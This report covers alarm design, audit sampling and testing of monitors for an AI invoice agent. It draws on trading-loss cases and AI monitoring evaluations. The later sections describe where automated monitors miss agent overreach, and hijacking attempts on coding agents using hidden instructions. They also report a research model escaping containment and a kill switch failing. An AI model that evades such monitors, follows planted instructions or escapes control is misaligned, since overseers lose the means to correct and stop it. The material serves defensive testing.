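A shorter list of alarms helps only if someone acts on it. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had a warning well over an hour before a software fault caused it to lose more than $460 million. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

In July 2012, Knight installed new software on the servers that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and that server still contained old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that named the order system and the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

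When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without counting how many shares it had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight's eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight's senior staff saw the trades accumulating on a monitoring screen when the market opened. But the screen raised no alerts and did not show account limits, so viewers had to know them already. One account filling with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Knight also had no clear rule on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then started running the old code as well.

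In the SEC's view, Knight could have prevented the loss by monitoring the emails. That may be partly hindsight, because staff can easily miss an email they usually ignore, and sending it to more people might only have produced more unread email. A limit that automatically stopped the orders would not have depended on staff reading the emails.

### Citigroup: 711 warnings in one window

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) gives a minute-by-minute account.

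The order system showed the trader 711 warnings in a single window, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which traders could not override, and which removed $248 billion from the order. The rest were soft warnings, and the trader dismissed all of them with one click. A second window showed the order's remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

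Missing data made the mistake harder to see. The warning about the order's total value showed only that the system could not find the figure. The field the trader used to check the order's size should have shown the quantity multiplied by a price. The price was missing, so the system used −1 and showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

The trading software then raised 284 alerts in six seconds about unusually large orders. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on leave, and the desk it had handed over to, which usually dealt with outside clients, didn't escalate them. A second team was monitoring, but its software filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team emailed the desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

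The trader had discovered the error on a separate screen that showed traders the risk on their own books, and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after placing it. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by then, and lost $48 million. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. A second UK regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined it £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

Automatic blocks and suspensions stopped about $418 billion of the $444 billion, while the alerts that relied on someone to respond stopped none of it. A hard block on an order's total value, like the one Citigroup's New York desk had used since 2013, would have stopped all $444 billion.

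### Decide which alarms block and which only notify

These two cases support automatically blocking actions that are fast, large or hard to reverse. But if the invoice agent's monitor held 1,000 correct actions a day, the staff would soon demand a way around it. The company should use blocks where a mistake would be expensive and false alarms are few, and notifications elsewhere.

| Alarm | Automatic response | Who follows up | If nobody responds |
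|---|---|---|---|
| First payment to a changed bank account | Hold the payment | A clerk telephones the supplier | The payment stays on hold |
| Total payments exceed the daily limit | Stop all payments | The finance manager | Payments stay stopped |
| Someone changes the agent's tools or limits without approval | Suspend the agent | Internal audit | The agent stays suspended |
| A payment under $5,000 is unusual for that supplier | Notify | A clerk, by the next working day | The finance manager gets the alarm, and further payments to the supplier wait |
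| The agent matches fewer invoices than usual | Add to the weekly report | The agent's owner | The audit committee discusses it |

The last column matters because people are sometimes busy, ill or on holiday. Each alarm needs a named person and a named deputy who knows what the alarms mean. Best and colleagues report that some organisations turn alarms into tickets in the system their IT departments use for faults. Each alarm then has an owner and a history, which it would not have if it were only emailed to a group, as happened at Knight.

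One interviewee suggested raising an alarm only after more than three months of exceptions, to avoid reacting to single events. That could suit a slow trend, such as a gradual rise in late approvals. It would be far too slow for a fraudulent change to a bank account, because the thief needs only one payment.

Alarms with the same cause should appear as one alarm. The Citigroup trader needed one warning that the order was thousands of times larger than intended, but got 711 messages about parts of it. But grouping must not make it easier to dismiss unrelated alarms together. A person who overrides a warning should have to give a reason for that particular warning, and a second person should have to agree if the amount is above a certain level.

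Checks should also block an action when data is missing. If the program that checks the agent's payments can't find the supplier's old account number, it should hold the payment until someone finds the number, rather than fill in a default value and carry on.

### Who may stop the agent, and how quickly

Anyone who follows up the agent's alarms should be able to stop it without asking permission, since most suppliers can wait a few hours for their money. Restarting the agent should require two people, one of whom does not report to the agent's owner. The written procedure should require staff to stop the agent before looking for the cause, because Knight's engineers made the problem worse by attempting a repair while the system was still trading.

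OpenAI has a similar rule for its most serious alarms. Under the procedure it published in August 2026, such an alarm goes to its safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An alarm that nobody can explain therefore leads to a pause, whereas in many organisations the activity would continue until someone proved there was a problem.

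OpenAI can now complete the final step, stopping the output of a research job, within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the monitoring software sends the job's identifier to a central system, and the job's next request for model output is refused. The delay comes from stored permissions, which remain valid for a short time after the order to stop, according to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng). If the central system fails, all requests are refused until someone restores it.

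But the 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop the job or the monitoring software triggers a stop. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring finding a concern, and the teams then had another 30 minutes to judge it. If every step took the maximum time, the job would run for just over an hour after the concern was found, longer than the 45 minutes in which Knight incurred its entire loss. The monitoring software can also pause a job by itself if the risk is high enough, according to 凤凰网, which avoids most of this delay.

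An invoice agent that takes 100,000 actions a day at a steady rate takes about 40 in 35 seconds and about 4,200 in an hour. In the earlier example, the agent changed the supplier's account number at 10:42 and paid the thief at 10:58. A person would have had 16 minutes to notice the alarm, understand it and stop the agent. An automatic hold on the payment would have given that person until the next day.

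The company should measure the time from the wrong action to the moment when the agent can do no more harm. It should record separately how long the monitor took to raise the alarm, how long a person took to open it, how long the decision took, and how long the agent took to stop. If nobody opens an alarm for four hours, stopping the agent in five seconds instead of 35 would make almost no difference.

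The stop may also fail. The Citigroup trader needed several attempts to cancel the order, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed when a research model escaped from a restricted training environment in September 2026. As a second way to stop an invoice agent's payments, the company can ask its bank to reject all instructions from the agent's account, whatever state the agent's software is in. Stopping the agent doesn't bring back money already sent, so the procedure should also include a phone number for the bank's fraud team and a way to list the latest payments.

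### Show the alarms that nobody has opened

Even a modest number of alarms can produce a backlog. The second-stage check in the earlier example leaves about 58 alarms a day. One reviewer with seven hours can open 42, so the backlog grows by about 16 a day. After 20 working days, about 320 alarms are waiting, which is nearly eight days' work. A new alarm at the back of the queue would then wait more than a week before somebody read it.

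Many dashboards would not make it obvious that alarms are going unattended. The average time to close an alarm covers only closed alarms, so it can improve while the backlog grows. A count of open alarms is better, but it doesn't distinguish alarms being investigated from those nobody has seen.

A more useful display for the payments office might read "320 alarms unopened, oldest 8 days, $410,000 already paid." It would sort the alarms first by the amount already paid, because the chance of recovering money usually falls with time. It would also show how many alarms were past their deadline and who was responsible for them that day. When an alarm about a large payment passes its deadline, the software should hold further payments to that supplier, so that ignoring the alarm has a consequence.

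The dashboard should count alarms that led to a telephone call or a check of the original documents separately from alarms that a reviewer only opened and closed. A reviewer who closes 300 alarms in an hour spends an average of 12 seconds on each, which is too little time to investigate. Reviewers should also record whether each alarm was a real failure, a false alarm or still uncertain. The company needs these records to calculate precision, and would need them as labelled examples if it ever trained a model to rank its alarms.

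The dashboard should also count the alarms that software removed before anyone saw them. At Citigroup, the second team saw eight alerts and had no reason to think there were 276 more. If the invoice agent's second-stage check discards 950 alarms a day, someone should investigate a random 20 of them each week. Even one wrong payment among those 20 would suggest that the check discards far too many alarms.

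The dashboard should also list every change to a threshold, with the date, the reason and the person who approved it. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share after its price had moved by 5%. In March 2020, when the pandemic made share prices unusually volatile, the bank raised that limit to 15%, and nobody reviewed the new limit until after the trade in May 2022. The FCA found that the old limit would have suspended more of the orders. Oversight can easily weaken this way in the years after a company automates, since raising a threshold produces fewer alarms and saves reviewers' time. A temporary change should expire on a fixed date, perhaps after 30 days, unless someone other than the agent's owner renews it.

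## Test the monitor with planted failures

A company that sets sensible thresholds and gives every alarm an owner may still not know how many wrong payments its monitor misses. To find out, it has to plant known errors and count how many the monitor and the staff find. An ordinary control test won't measure this, because it checks whether someone carried out a control, and the sampled payments may contain no errors.

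### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a tester picks 25 of the year's payments at random and finds that the manager approved all of them. The manager may still have failed to approve some of the others. If the failure rate were 11.3%, the chance of drawing 25 approved payments would be 0.887²⁵, or about 5%. The tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 11%.

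For a sample of *n* payments with no failures, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, taken from a US accounting institute's audit guide, also covers samples with failures.

| Payments sampled | Missing approvals found | Highest likely failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11.3% |
| 25 | 1 | 17.7% |
| 25 | 2 | 23.2% |
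| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |

A tester who finds two missing approvals among 25 payments can't rule out a failure rate as high as 23%. In its audit manual for federal agencies, GAO (2026) lets auditors who expect no failures test 45 items. If all 45 pass, they can be 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 5%. GAO generally accepts 90% confidence because auditors also learn about the controls from other work.

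These percentages all measure how often somebody failed to carry out the control. GAO's example of a failure is an invoice that no authorised person has approved and initialled. A tester who repeats the manager's check learns more than a tester who only looks for initials, but only if the sample includes an invoice that the manager should have rejected. If 1% of invoices are wrong, a sample of 25 has a 78% chance of containing none of them. If 0.1% are wrong, the chance is 97.5%.

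Software that tests every payment removes the uncertainty that comes from sampling. AICPA & CIMA's *The impact of automation on control testing* (2024) describes such testing, in which auditors compare the failures found with an "acceptable failure rate". But the PCAOB's *AS 2315* distinguishes sampling risk from nonsampling risk, which covers every other way an audit can go wrong. A larger sample doesn't reduce nonsampling risk, so checking every payment still won't reveal careless approvals.

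### When auditors may rely on an old test

The PCAOB lets auditors rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if the control is unchanged, a practice it calls benchmarking. The first test establishes a baseline. In later years, once the auditor confirms that the program hasn't changed, they may skip the specific tests of how it operates. The company's controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must also be effective, and the auditor must keep testing them.

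In the first year, the auditor tests the script that matches invoices with orders and deliveries by entering four invoices: one correct, one with the wrong price, one with the wrong quantity and one with no delivery record. The script should pay the first and block the others. Because it makes the same comparison every time, these four results are good evidence of how it will handle the thousands of invoices that follow. The next year, the auditor can look up when the engineers last compiled the script, and test the controls over who can change it.

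A program can also stop working properly without changing. The PCAOB gives the example of a program that calculates interest, which depends on a correct table of rates. It also warns that a control may rest on an assumption that no longer holds, such as that every amount in a file is positive. For example, a script might add up each supplier's weekly payments to catch invoices split to avoid the $10,000 approval limit. Two payments of $7,500 would trigger it. But if the supplier also issued a $6,000 credit that week, the total would be $9,000 and the script would not flag them. Auditors therefore have to establish a new baseline from time to time, even for a program that hasn't changed.

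### Why an AI agent needs repeated tests

Benchmarking works because a few test cases can represent all the others and the auditor can tell when the program has changed, but we can't safely assume either about an AI agent.

An agent may handle the same invoice correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, because many models choose their output partly at random. The company can reduce the randomness, but that only makes the agent more consistent on invoices it has already seen. It could still misread a new supplier's layout, and the model contains no short rule that an auditor could read to learn which layouts cause trouble. The emails and documents the agent reads can also change what it does, much as the rate table changes the interest calculation, but the emails and documents are different for every job.

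The model may change because a vendor updates it or the company switches to a cheaper one. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) also asks whether a coordinating agent can choose which model to use for each task. If it can, two invoices that arrive on the same morning may go to different models, and the company can learn little about one model by testing the other.

A change to the agent's instructions may be as small as one sentence. If a manager adds "pay urgent invoices the same day", the agent may start paying before anyone has phoned the supplier. No program code has changed, so a report of compilation dates would not show the new instruction.

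A new tool lets an agent fail in ways that the old test could not have included. Once the agent can edit supplier records, for example, it can enter a thief's account number, and the company has no test results for this kind of error.

The ordinary software around the agent can still qualify for benchmarking, but only if the agent can't edit it or the settings it uses. This software includes the matching script, the hold on payments to recently changed accounts, the daily payment limit, the list of who may use which tool, and the program that compares the agent's log with the bank statement.

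A second AI model that reviews the agent's actions does not qualify for benchmarking, even if the company's paperwork lists it as an automated control. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI developer Anthropic, uses both kinds of check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that fixed lists let through low-risk actions such as reading files, while a model judges the riskier ones. An auditor could benchmark the lists but would have to keep testing the model. A company can therefore spend less on retesting if it puts more of its protection into fixed rules.

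### Planted errors in healthcare purchasing records

Accounting researchers have used planted errors to evaluate monitoring software. In 2014 Alexander Kogan, Michael Alles, Miklos Vasarhelyi and Jia Wu published *Design and Evaluation of a Continuous Data Level Auditing System*, which used nine months of purchasing data from ten healthcare facilities.

Kogan and colleagues' system had two layers. Fixed rules first picked out exceptions, and statistical models then looked for anomalies in the remaining data. The models predicted each figure from the normal relationship between orders, deliveries and payments, and flagged any that fell too far from the prediction. Kogan and colleagues planted errors in the data. Because they knew where these errors were, they could calculate the detection rate directly by counting how many the models missed. They also counted how many correct figures the models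 flagged.

They also compared daily with weekly data. Adding up figures can hide an error. Suppose a facility normally receives 1,000 items a day, and someone enters 500 too many on a Tuesday. Tuesday's total is 50% too high, but the total for a five-day week is only 10% too high. If the 500 extra items are spread evenly over the week, each day is also only 10% too high. Daily totals usually vary more than weekly ones, so a 10% error may then be harder to spot in the daily data.

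The models performed better when the simulation corrected each anomaly before the next day's prediction. An uncorrected error becomes part of the history a model uses to make predictions. If Tuesday's extra 500 items stay in the records, the model may later predict too many payments and flag correct figures, or miss another inflated one. Quick follow-up therefore limits the damage from the first error and improves later detection.

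The improvement is probably smaller in practice. The simulation assumed that someone investigated each anomaly within a day and entered the right figure, but a real payments office may have hundreds of unopened alarms. Any genuine errors already in the healthcare data also counted as normal. The models used totals, so they would be poor at detecting a payment of the right amount to the wrong account.

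### What tests of deployed agents have found

In 2026, Anthropic planted failures in a test of Claude Code. The agent had been asking users to approve each action, and the company wanted to know whether an automated check would be safer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Approving the request did not run the command.

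Testers rejected only 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Having a person check the same requests as the software would have added very little. The testers rejected six commands that the automated check had allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%) and missed 110. A company that counts routine human approval as a second line of defence may therefore get less than one percentage point of extra protection from it.

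These figures may make people look worse than they are. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a finance manager approving a real payment might be more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Still, the gap is large, and the drop in performance during long sessions is a good reason not to rely on one person to approve payments all day.

Detection also depends on the kind of failure. In an earlier Anthropic test, the automated check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. A company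 that had tested only the artificial cases would have overestimated how well the check detects real ones.

The same test shows that a second-stage check can make a monitor miss more real cases. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the real cases and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut these false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of real cases missed to 17%.

In *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), Apollo Research, an outside company that evaluates AI models, inserted failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the failures that the check had missed. After Anthropic changed the check, Apollo retested it on a set that Anthropic had never seen. On that set, the revised check caught about half of the failures that the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the original had caught. Across both sets, the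 share missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic would not have discovered the new misses if it had retested only the earlier misses.

Companies also test their monitoring of the agents they use internally. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that outsiders cannot judge from the published results how well this monitoring works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial records of an agent's misbehaviour, but not how many of those records get past later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies also publish the share of planted cases that reviewers escalate and how long detection takes.

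METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has helped with longer tests of this kind. One of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring, and METR published the results in October. Both tests found weaknesses the companies hadn't known about, which suggests that a company's own tests are not enough.

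### Plan a test for the invoice agent

Someone other than the monitor's designer should choose the failures, since designers tend to test for problems their design already handles. Internal audit could start with published frauds and the company's own wrong payments and near misses, then ask what else the agent has the power to do.

| Planted failure | What should catch it |
|---|---|
| An email from a false address changes a supplier's bank details | The payment hold and the telephone call |
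| A supplier's invoice arrives twice with slightly different numbers | The duplicate check |
| An invoice bills for goods that never arrived | The comparison with delivery records |
| The agent uses a manager's approval for a different, larger payment | The approval check or a reviewer |
| An engineer raises the payment limit without permission | The nightly comparison of settings |
| A payment appears on the bank statement but not in the agent's log | The monthly reconciliation |

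The tester can plant a failure in the agent's input or in its actions. If the tester sends the agent a false email and the agent ignores it, the agent has done well, but the monitor has had nothing to detect. To measure the monitor's detection rate, the tester also has to insert a wrong action that looks as though the agent made it, such as a change of account number. The company should run both tests and report the results separately.

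The tests should not put real money at risk. The company can create a fictitious supplier with a plausible name, a payment history and a bank account that the company owns. The company's bank can agree in advance to return any payment that gets through. For some tests, the company can follow Anthropic's example and alter only what the reviewer sees. It should never plant a failure in a real supplier's record, because a forgotten test could then send that supplier's money to the wrong place.

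Two people outside the payments office should keep a sealed list of the planted failures, with a date by which they will remove each one. They need to remove them all before the month-end accounts. They also need to answer the phone number listed for the test supplier, because a good reviewer will call it. The bank's fraud team should have the test account number, so that a clerk's report doesn't start a criminal investigation.

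Staff should know that the company runs such tests, but not when, or what the planted failures look like. They must treat every alarm as real, or someone may dismiss a genuine theft as another test. When staff miss a planted failure, the company should change the process or the workload rather than punish them, because people who fear punishment will look for ways to recognise the tests.

The planted failures also have to be rare. If a reviewer usually sees one real error a week and the test adds ten a day, the reviewer will look harder, and the test will overstate how well they normally catch errors. Spreading 59 failures over a quarter means about one each working day. Some should arrive late on a Friday, at the end of a long shift, or while the usual reviewer is on leave.

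The company should record how far each planted failure gets. The invented figures below illustrate how a monitor with an excellent detection rate can be part of a mediocre process.

| Stage | Planted failures | Share of 59 |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor raised an alarm | 57 | 97% |
| The alarm passed the second-stage check | 52 | 88% |
| Someone opened it before the deadline | 44 | 75% |
| The reviewer recognised a real failure | 40 | 68% |
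| Someone stopped the payment before the money left | 38 | 64% |

The monitor flagged 97% of these failures, but the company is protected from only 64% of them. The largest part of that gap is eight alarms that nobody opened in time, which a better monitor would not fix.

The company should time each stage, as it does for real alarms, as well as the correction of the records afterwards. If someone stops a payment to a false account but leaves the false number on file, the company will pay the next invoice to the same account. The correction is complete only when someone has restored the right number and checked for other payments to the false one.

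### What 59 out of 59 means

A monitor with a true detection rate of 95% would have a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of catching 59 planted failures in a row. If a monitor catches all 59, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its detection rate is at least 95%. With 58 failures the chance would be 5.1%, just above the 5% limit, though GAO's manual rounds and gives 58 as the sample size for the equivalent control test.

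| Failures planted | Failures missed | Detection rate supported (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | At least 86% |
| 59 | 0 | At least 95% |
| 59 | 1 | At least 92% |
| 93 | 1 | At least 95% |
| 299 | 0 | At least 99% |

A good monitor can easily fail a test that requires a perfect score. One that detects 98% of failures has only a 30% chance of catching all 59. A company whose monitor misses one should report that the test supports a detection rate of at least 92%, and investigate the miss. It should not plant more failures until the result looks better, because a company that can keep extending a test will eventually pass it. GAO similarly tells its auditors not to enlarge a failed sample and then judge it by the same table.

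The 95% applies only to the types of failure in the test, in the proportions planted. If the company spreads 59 failures over six types, it has about ten of each. Catching all ten of one type supports a detection rate of only 74% for that type. To claim 95% for false changes of bank details, the company has to plant 59 of those. It will probably want to do this for the one or two types that could cost the most, and accept weaker evidence for the rest.

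The failures must also differ from each other. Fifty-nine copies of the same false email amount to little more than one test, particularly of a fixed rule, which will catch all of them or none. Larger studies can also repeat tests this way. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic hired, tried 72 ways of hijacking coding agents with hidden instructions and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. If all 720 were independent, the true success rate for attacks of this kind would be at most about 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario always gave the same result, there would be only 72 independent tests, and the limit would be about 4%.

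Planted failures test the monitor only on types of failure that someone thought of. In PwC's example, the agents together paid too much commission even though each action was authorised. A tester working from a list of forbidden actions would not have planted that failure.

### Test again after every change

Results can go out of date quickly. Trajectory Labs also tested a rival OpenAI product, but OpenAI had released a new version by the time Anthropic published the comparison. Anthropic said the new version could change the results. Apollo Research expects to repeat its tests when developers release a new version of a monitor, or when the monitored models become riskier.

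An invoice agent may change every few weeks, and the company can't run a three-month test each time. It can instead keep a library of several hundred recorded failures and several thousand correct actions, and run the monitor on them in an isolated copy of the system, which takes little staff time. The correct actions are needed to measure false alarms, since a monitor that flags everything would catch every planted failure. KPMG similarly recommends testing unusual cases and comparing an agent's output with results known to be good.

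The company should run the whole library before putting any new model, instruction, tool, threshold or monitor into use. It should also run it weekly when nothing is supposed to have changed, because a sudden drop in detection may be the first sign that a vendor has updated a model without telling its customers.

Recorded failures become less useful over time. Engineers adjust the monitor until it catches them, and a new model may make mistakes the old one never made. Internal audit should keep part of the library hidden from the engineers and add new failures every quarter, including any real ones the monitor missed. When the agent changes, someone should also test the new version on difficult invoices to see what it does wrong.

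The library tests only the software. The live test with unsuspecting reviewers should continue all year, with about one planted failure each working day. That gives a fresh set of 59 each quarter and would show if reviewers became less attentive, even if the agent and the monitor had not changed.

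## Report failures and bring in outside examiners

A company that has tested its monitor knows about some of the failures the monitor misses. Someone then has to report those failures to the people who can act on them, and the history of section 404 suggests that the person may regret reporting them.

Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, studied companies that restated their accounts, comparing those that had reported a material weakness beforehand with those that had not. They found no evidence that not reporting a weakness made penalties more likely for the companies, their managers or their auditors. Companies that had reported one were more likely to face a class-action lawsuit, lose top managers and change auditor. Weaker evidence suggested that they also faced more SEC sanctions.

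According to a press release summarised by Global Compliance News, an earlier warning made a lawsuit 5–10% more likely, a change of auditor 6–9% more likely, and a change of top management 15–26% more likely. These figures may be percentage points or proportions of the original risk. If investors sued 20% of the companies that gave no earlier warning, "10% more likely" could mean they sued either 30% or 22% of those that did.

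Rice and colleagues suggest that a warning makes it hard for managers to claim later that they didn't know about the problem. The companies that gave warnings may also have had worse problems, which would have brought more lawsuits and dismissals whatever they disclosed. Either way, a finance director looking at what happened to other companies would see little reward for giving a warning.

However, the comparison covers only companies that ended up restating, so it leaves out any that reported a weakness, repaired it and never published a wrong figure. Suppose a weakness has a 10% chance of leading to a restatement, and reporting it prompts a repair that cuts the chance to 4%. If finance directors lose their jobs after 40% of restatements when they hadn't reported the weakness and 50% when they had, the overall risk of losing the job is 4% for a director who stays silent and 2% for one who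 reports. Reporting is safer here only because the company made the repair.

Global Compliance News also warns companies not to treat the study as advice. If the SEC found that a company had deliberately withheld a material weakness, it would probably act against the individuals responsible, including any audit committee members who knew about it.

The manager who owns the invoice agent has a similar choice. If she reports that it paid $48,200 to a thief, and another thief succeeds in March, her report proves that she knew of the risk. If she instead records the first payment as a supplier dispute, the second payment looks like bad luck.

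### Count failures from the day somebody finds them

Section 404 gives companies a reason to repair weak controls before year-end, because the published conclusion depends on the state of the controls on that day. But Graham and Bedard (2013) found that companies had repaired only about a quarter of the detected deficiencies by then. Many of the rest were probably minor deficiencies, which companies can leave out of the public report, so they had little reason to hurry.

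A single reporting date also hides failures that companies repaired before that date. A control that failed from February to October and worked in December counts as effective. The invoice agent's dashboard would have the same fault if it showed only the state of each control on the last day of the month. It should list every failure during the month, with the dates it began, was found, and was repaired.

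The deadline for a repair should run from the day of discovery. The company might allow 30 days for an ordinary deficiency and one day for a deficiency that lets money leave the company. The software should report overdue repairs to the audit committee, so that no manager has to decide whether to mention them.

### Experienced examiners give earlier warnings

Auditors found most of the unrepaired deficiencies in the files that Bedard and Graham studied, but some auditors are better at this than others. Audit offices that have many section 404(b) clients, or that have examined the same client's controls for many years, are more likely to report a material weakness before the resulting restatement comes to light. When these offices report a weakness, they are also more likely to find the errors it caused before those errors lead to a restatement. Expertise in the client's industry helps only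 with reporting the weakness in time.

These are correlations, and experienced offices may attract clients that are easier to audit. A long relationship can also make an auditor reluctant to embarrass a client. Still, the results give reason to doubt that an examiner who visits once for a few weeks will find much.

DeFond and Lennox (2017) studied how auditors' work on internal controls changes after inspections by the PCAOB, which reviews a selection of each firm's audits. After inspectors reported more faults in this work, the auditors gave more adverse opinions to clients whose accounts contained misstatements at the time. This suggests that the auditors were identifying real problems, not just becoming more cautious. They also charged higher fees, which suggests that they did more work.

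### Which companies need an auditor's report on their controls

Under the rules in force when the SEC proposed its changes in May 2026, a company generally needs an auditor's report on its controls if its publicly held shares are worth at least $700 million, or if they are worth at least $75 million and its annual revenue is at least $100 million. Many recently listed companies are exempt for up to five years.

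The SEC estimates that 26.7% of companies would no longer need the auditor's report under the proposed $2 billion threshold, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. About 6,000 companies file, so that is roughly 1,600 companies. The existing thresholds apply until a final rule takes effect, and an example of the transition from the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) starts in 2027.

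The companies that would still need an outside examination account for 93.5% of the value of publicly held shares, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. The proposal would therefore keep the examination where the most money is at stake. But the largest companies restated least often in the SEC's figures for 2014 to 2016, which means many failures would happen at companies without an outside examination.

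A company with dozens of AI agents has the same problem in choosing which to examine. Every year, it could have an outsider examine the agents that handle the most money and a few of the others, chosen at random. The owner of an agent that handles little money would then know that it might be examined, even though the company could not afford to examine every agent.

### Do better inspection results mean better audits?

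The PCAOB's inspectors report the share of audits they reviewed in which the firm lacked enough evidence to support its opinion on a company's accounts or controls. At the Big Four, the largest audit firms, this share fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) also gives the results for each firm and for two smaller ones.

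| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The fall at the Big Four is too large to be luck. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, puts the odds of a chance improvement between 2024 and 2025 at 1 in 14,000. But inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so the samples are not random. The fall could also come from a change in which audits they chose or how strictly they judged them.

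The firms say their audits improved. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The rates were already falling before 2025, and they fell at the two smaller firms too. Ho and Flook add that preliminary findings in 2025 had also suggested a decline. The PCAOB's new chair took office only in February 2026, so changes under the new board probably don't explain the whole improvement.

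Kramer is sceptical. He calculates that the 2025 rate would have been 14–17% if the earlier trend had continued. The SEC had meanwhile cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private. The dates of the four final reports span nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer suspects that one or more firms persuaded the board to remove findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

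At Deloitte, at least, inspectors selected audits in much the same way in 2024 and 2025. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) shows that they chose 48 audits for their risk and 12 at random each year. They reviewed more audits that covered controls (57, up from 50), but cited the standard for control audits twice, down from 11 times. Deloitte may have become much better at testing controls, or the inspectors may have become more lenient. The PCAOB warns that results from different years may not be comparable, because inspectors look at different audits and different parts of them.

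Comparing the draft reports with the final ones would help distinguish between the two explanations. The PCAOB has to keep the drafts confidential, but audit firms may discuss them with their clients' audit committees, and Kramer suggests that the committees ask about them. If the drafts had listed 40 deficient audits and the final reports listed 20, removed findings would account for most of the fall. The reasons for each removal would show whether the inspectors had been too harsh or the board too generous.

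A blind review would be a stronger test. Experienced reviewers would get a mix of audit files from 2024 and 2025, without the dates or the original verdicts. If they failed about 20% of the 2024 files and 8% of the 2025 files, the audits had probably improved. If they failed the same share of both, the inspectors had probably changed their standards.

Settling the question by counting restatements would take much longer. Inspectors reviewed 256 Big Four audits in 2025, and at the SEC's rate of 1.5% a year for the largest companies, only about four of those clients would restate. Inspectors also usually can't tell whether a client's accounts are wrong, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but have no direct access to its books.

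The PCAOB's new board plans to inspect each firm's system of quality control instead of looking for deficiencies in particular audits, according to Accounting Today. That could uncover the causes of deficiencies across many audits. But it would replace a count of poorly supported audit opinions with a judgment about procedures. By law, criticisms of a firm's quality control also stay private if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months.

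A company that hires an examiner for its invoice agent can reduce this uncertainty. Each year, it can ask the examiner to rejudge a few dozen of the previous year's cases without seeing the old verdicts. If the examiner now passes cases that failed last year, an improvement in the agent's results may only mean that the examiner has become more lenient.

### AI companies admit outside examiners

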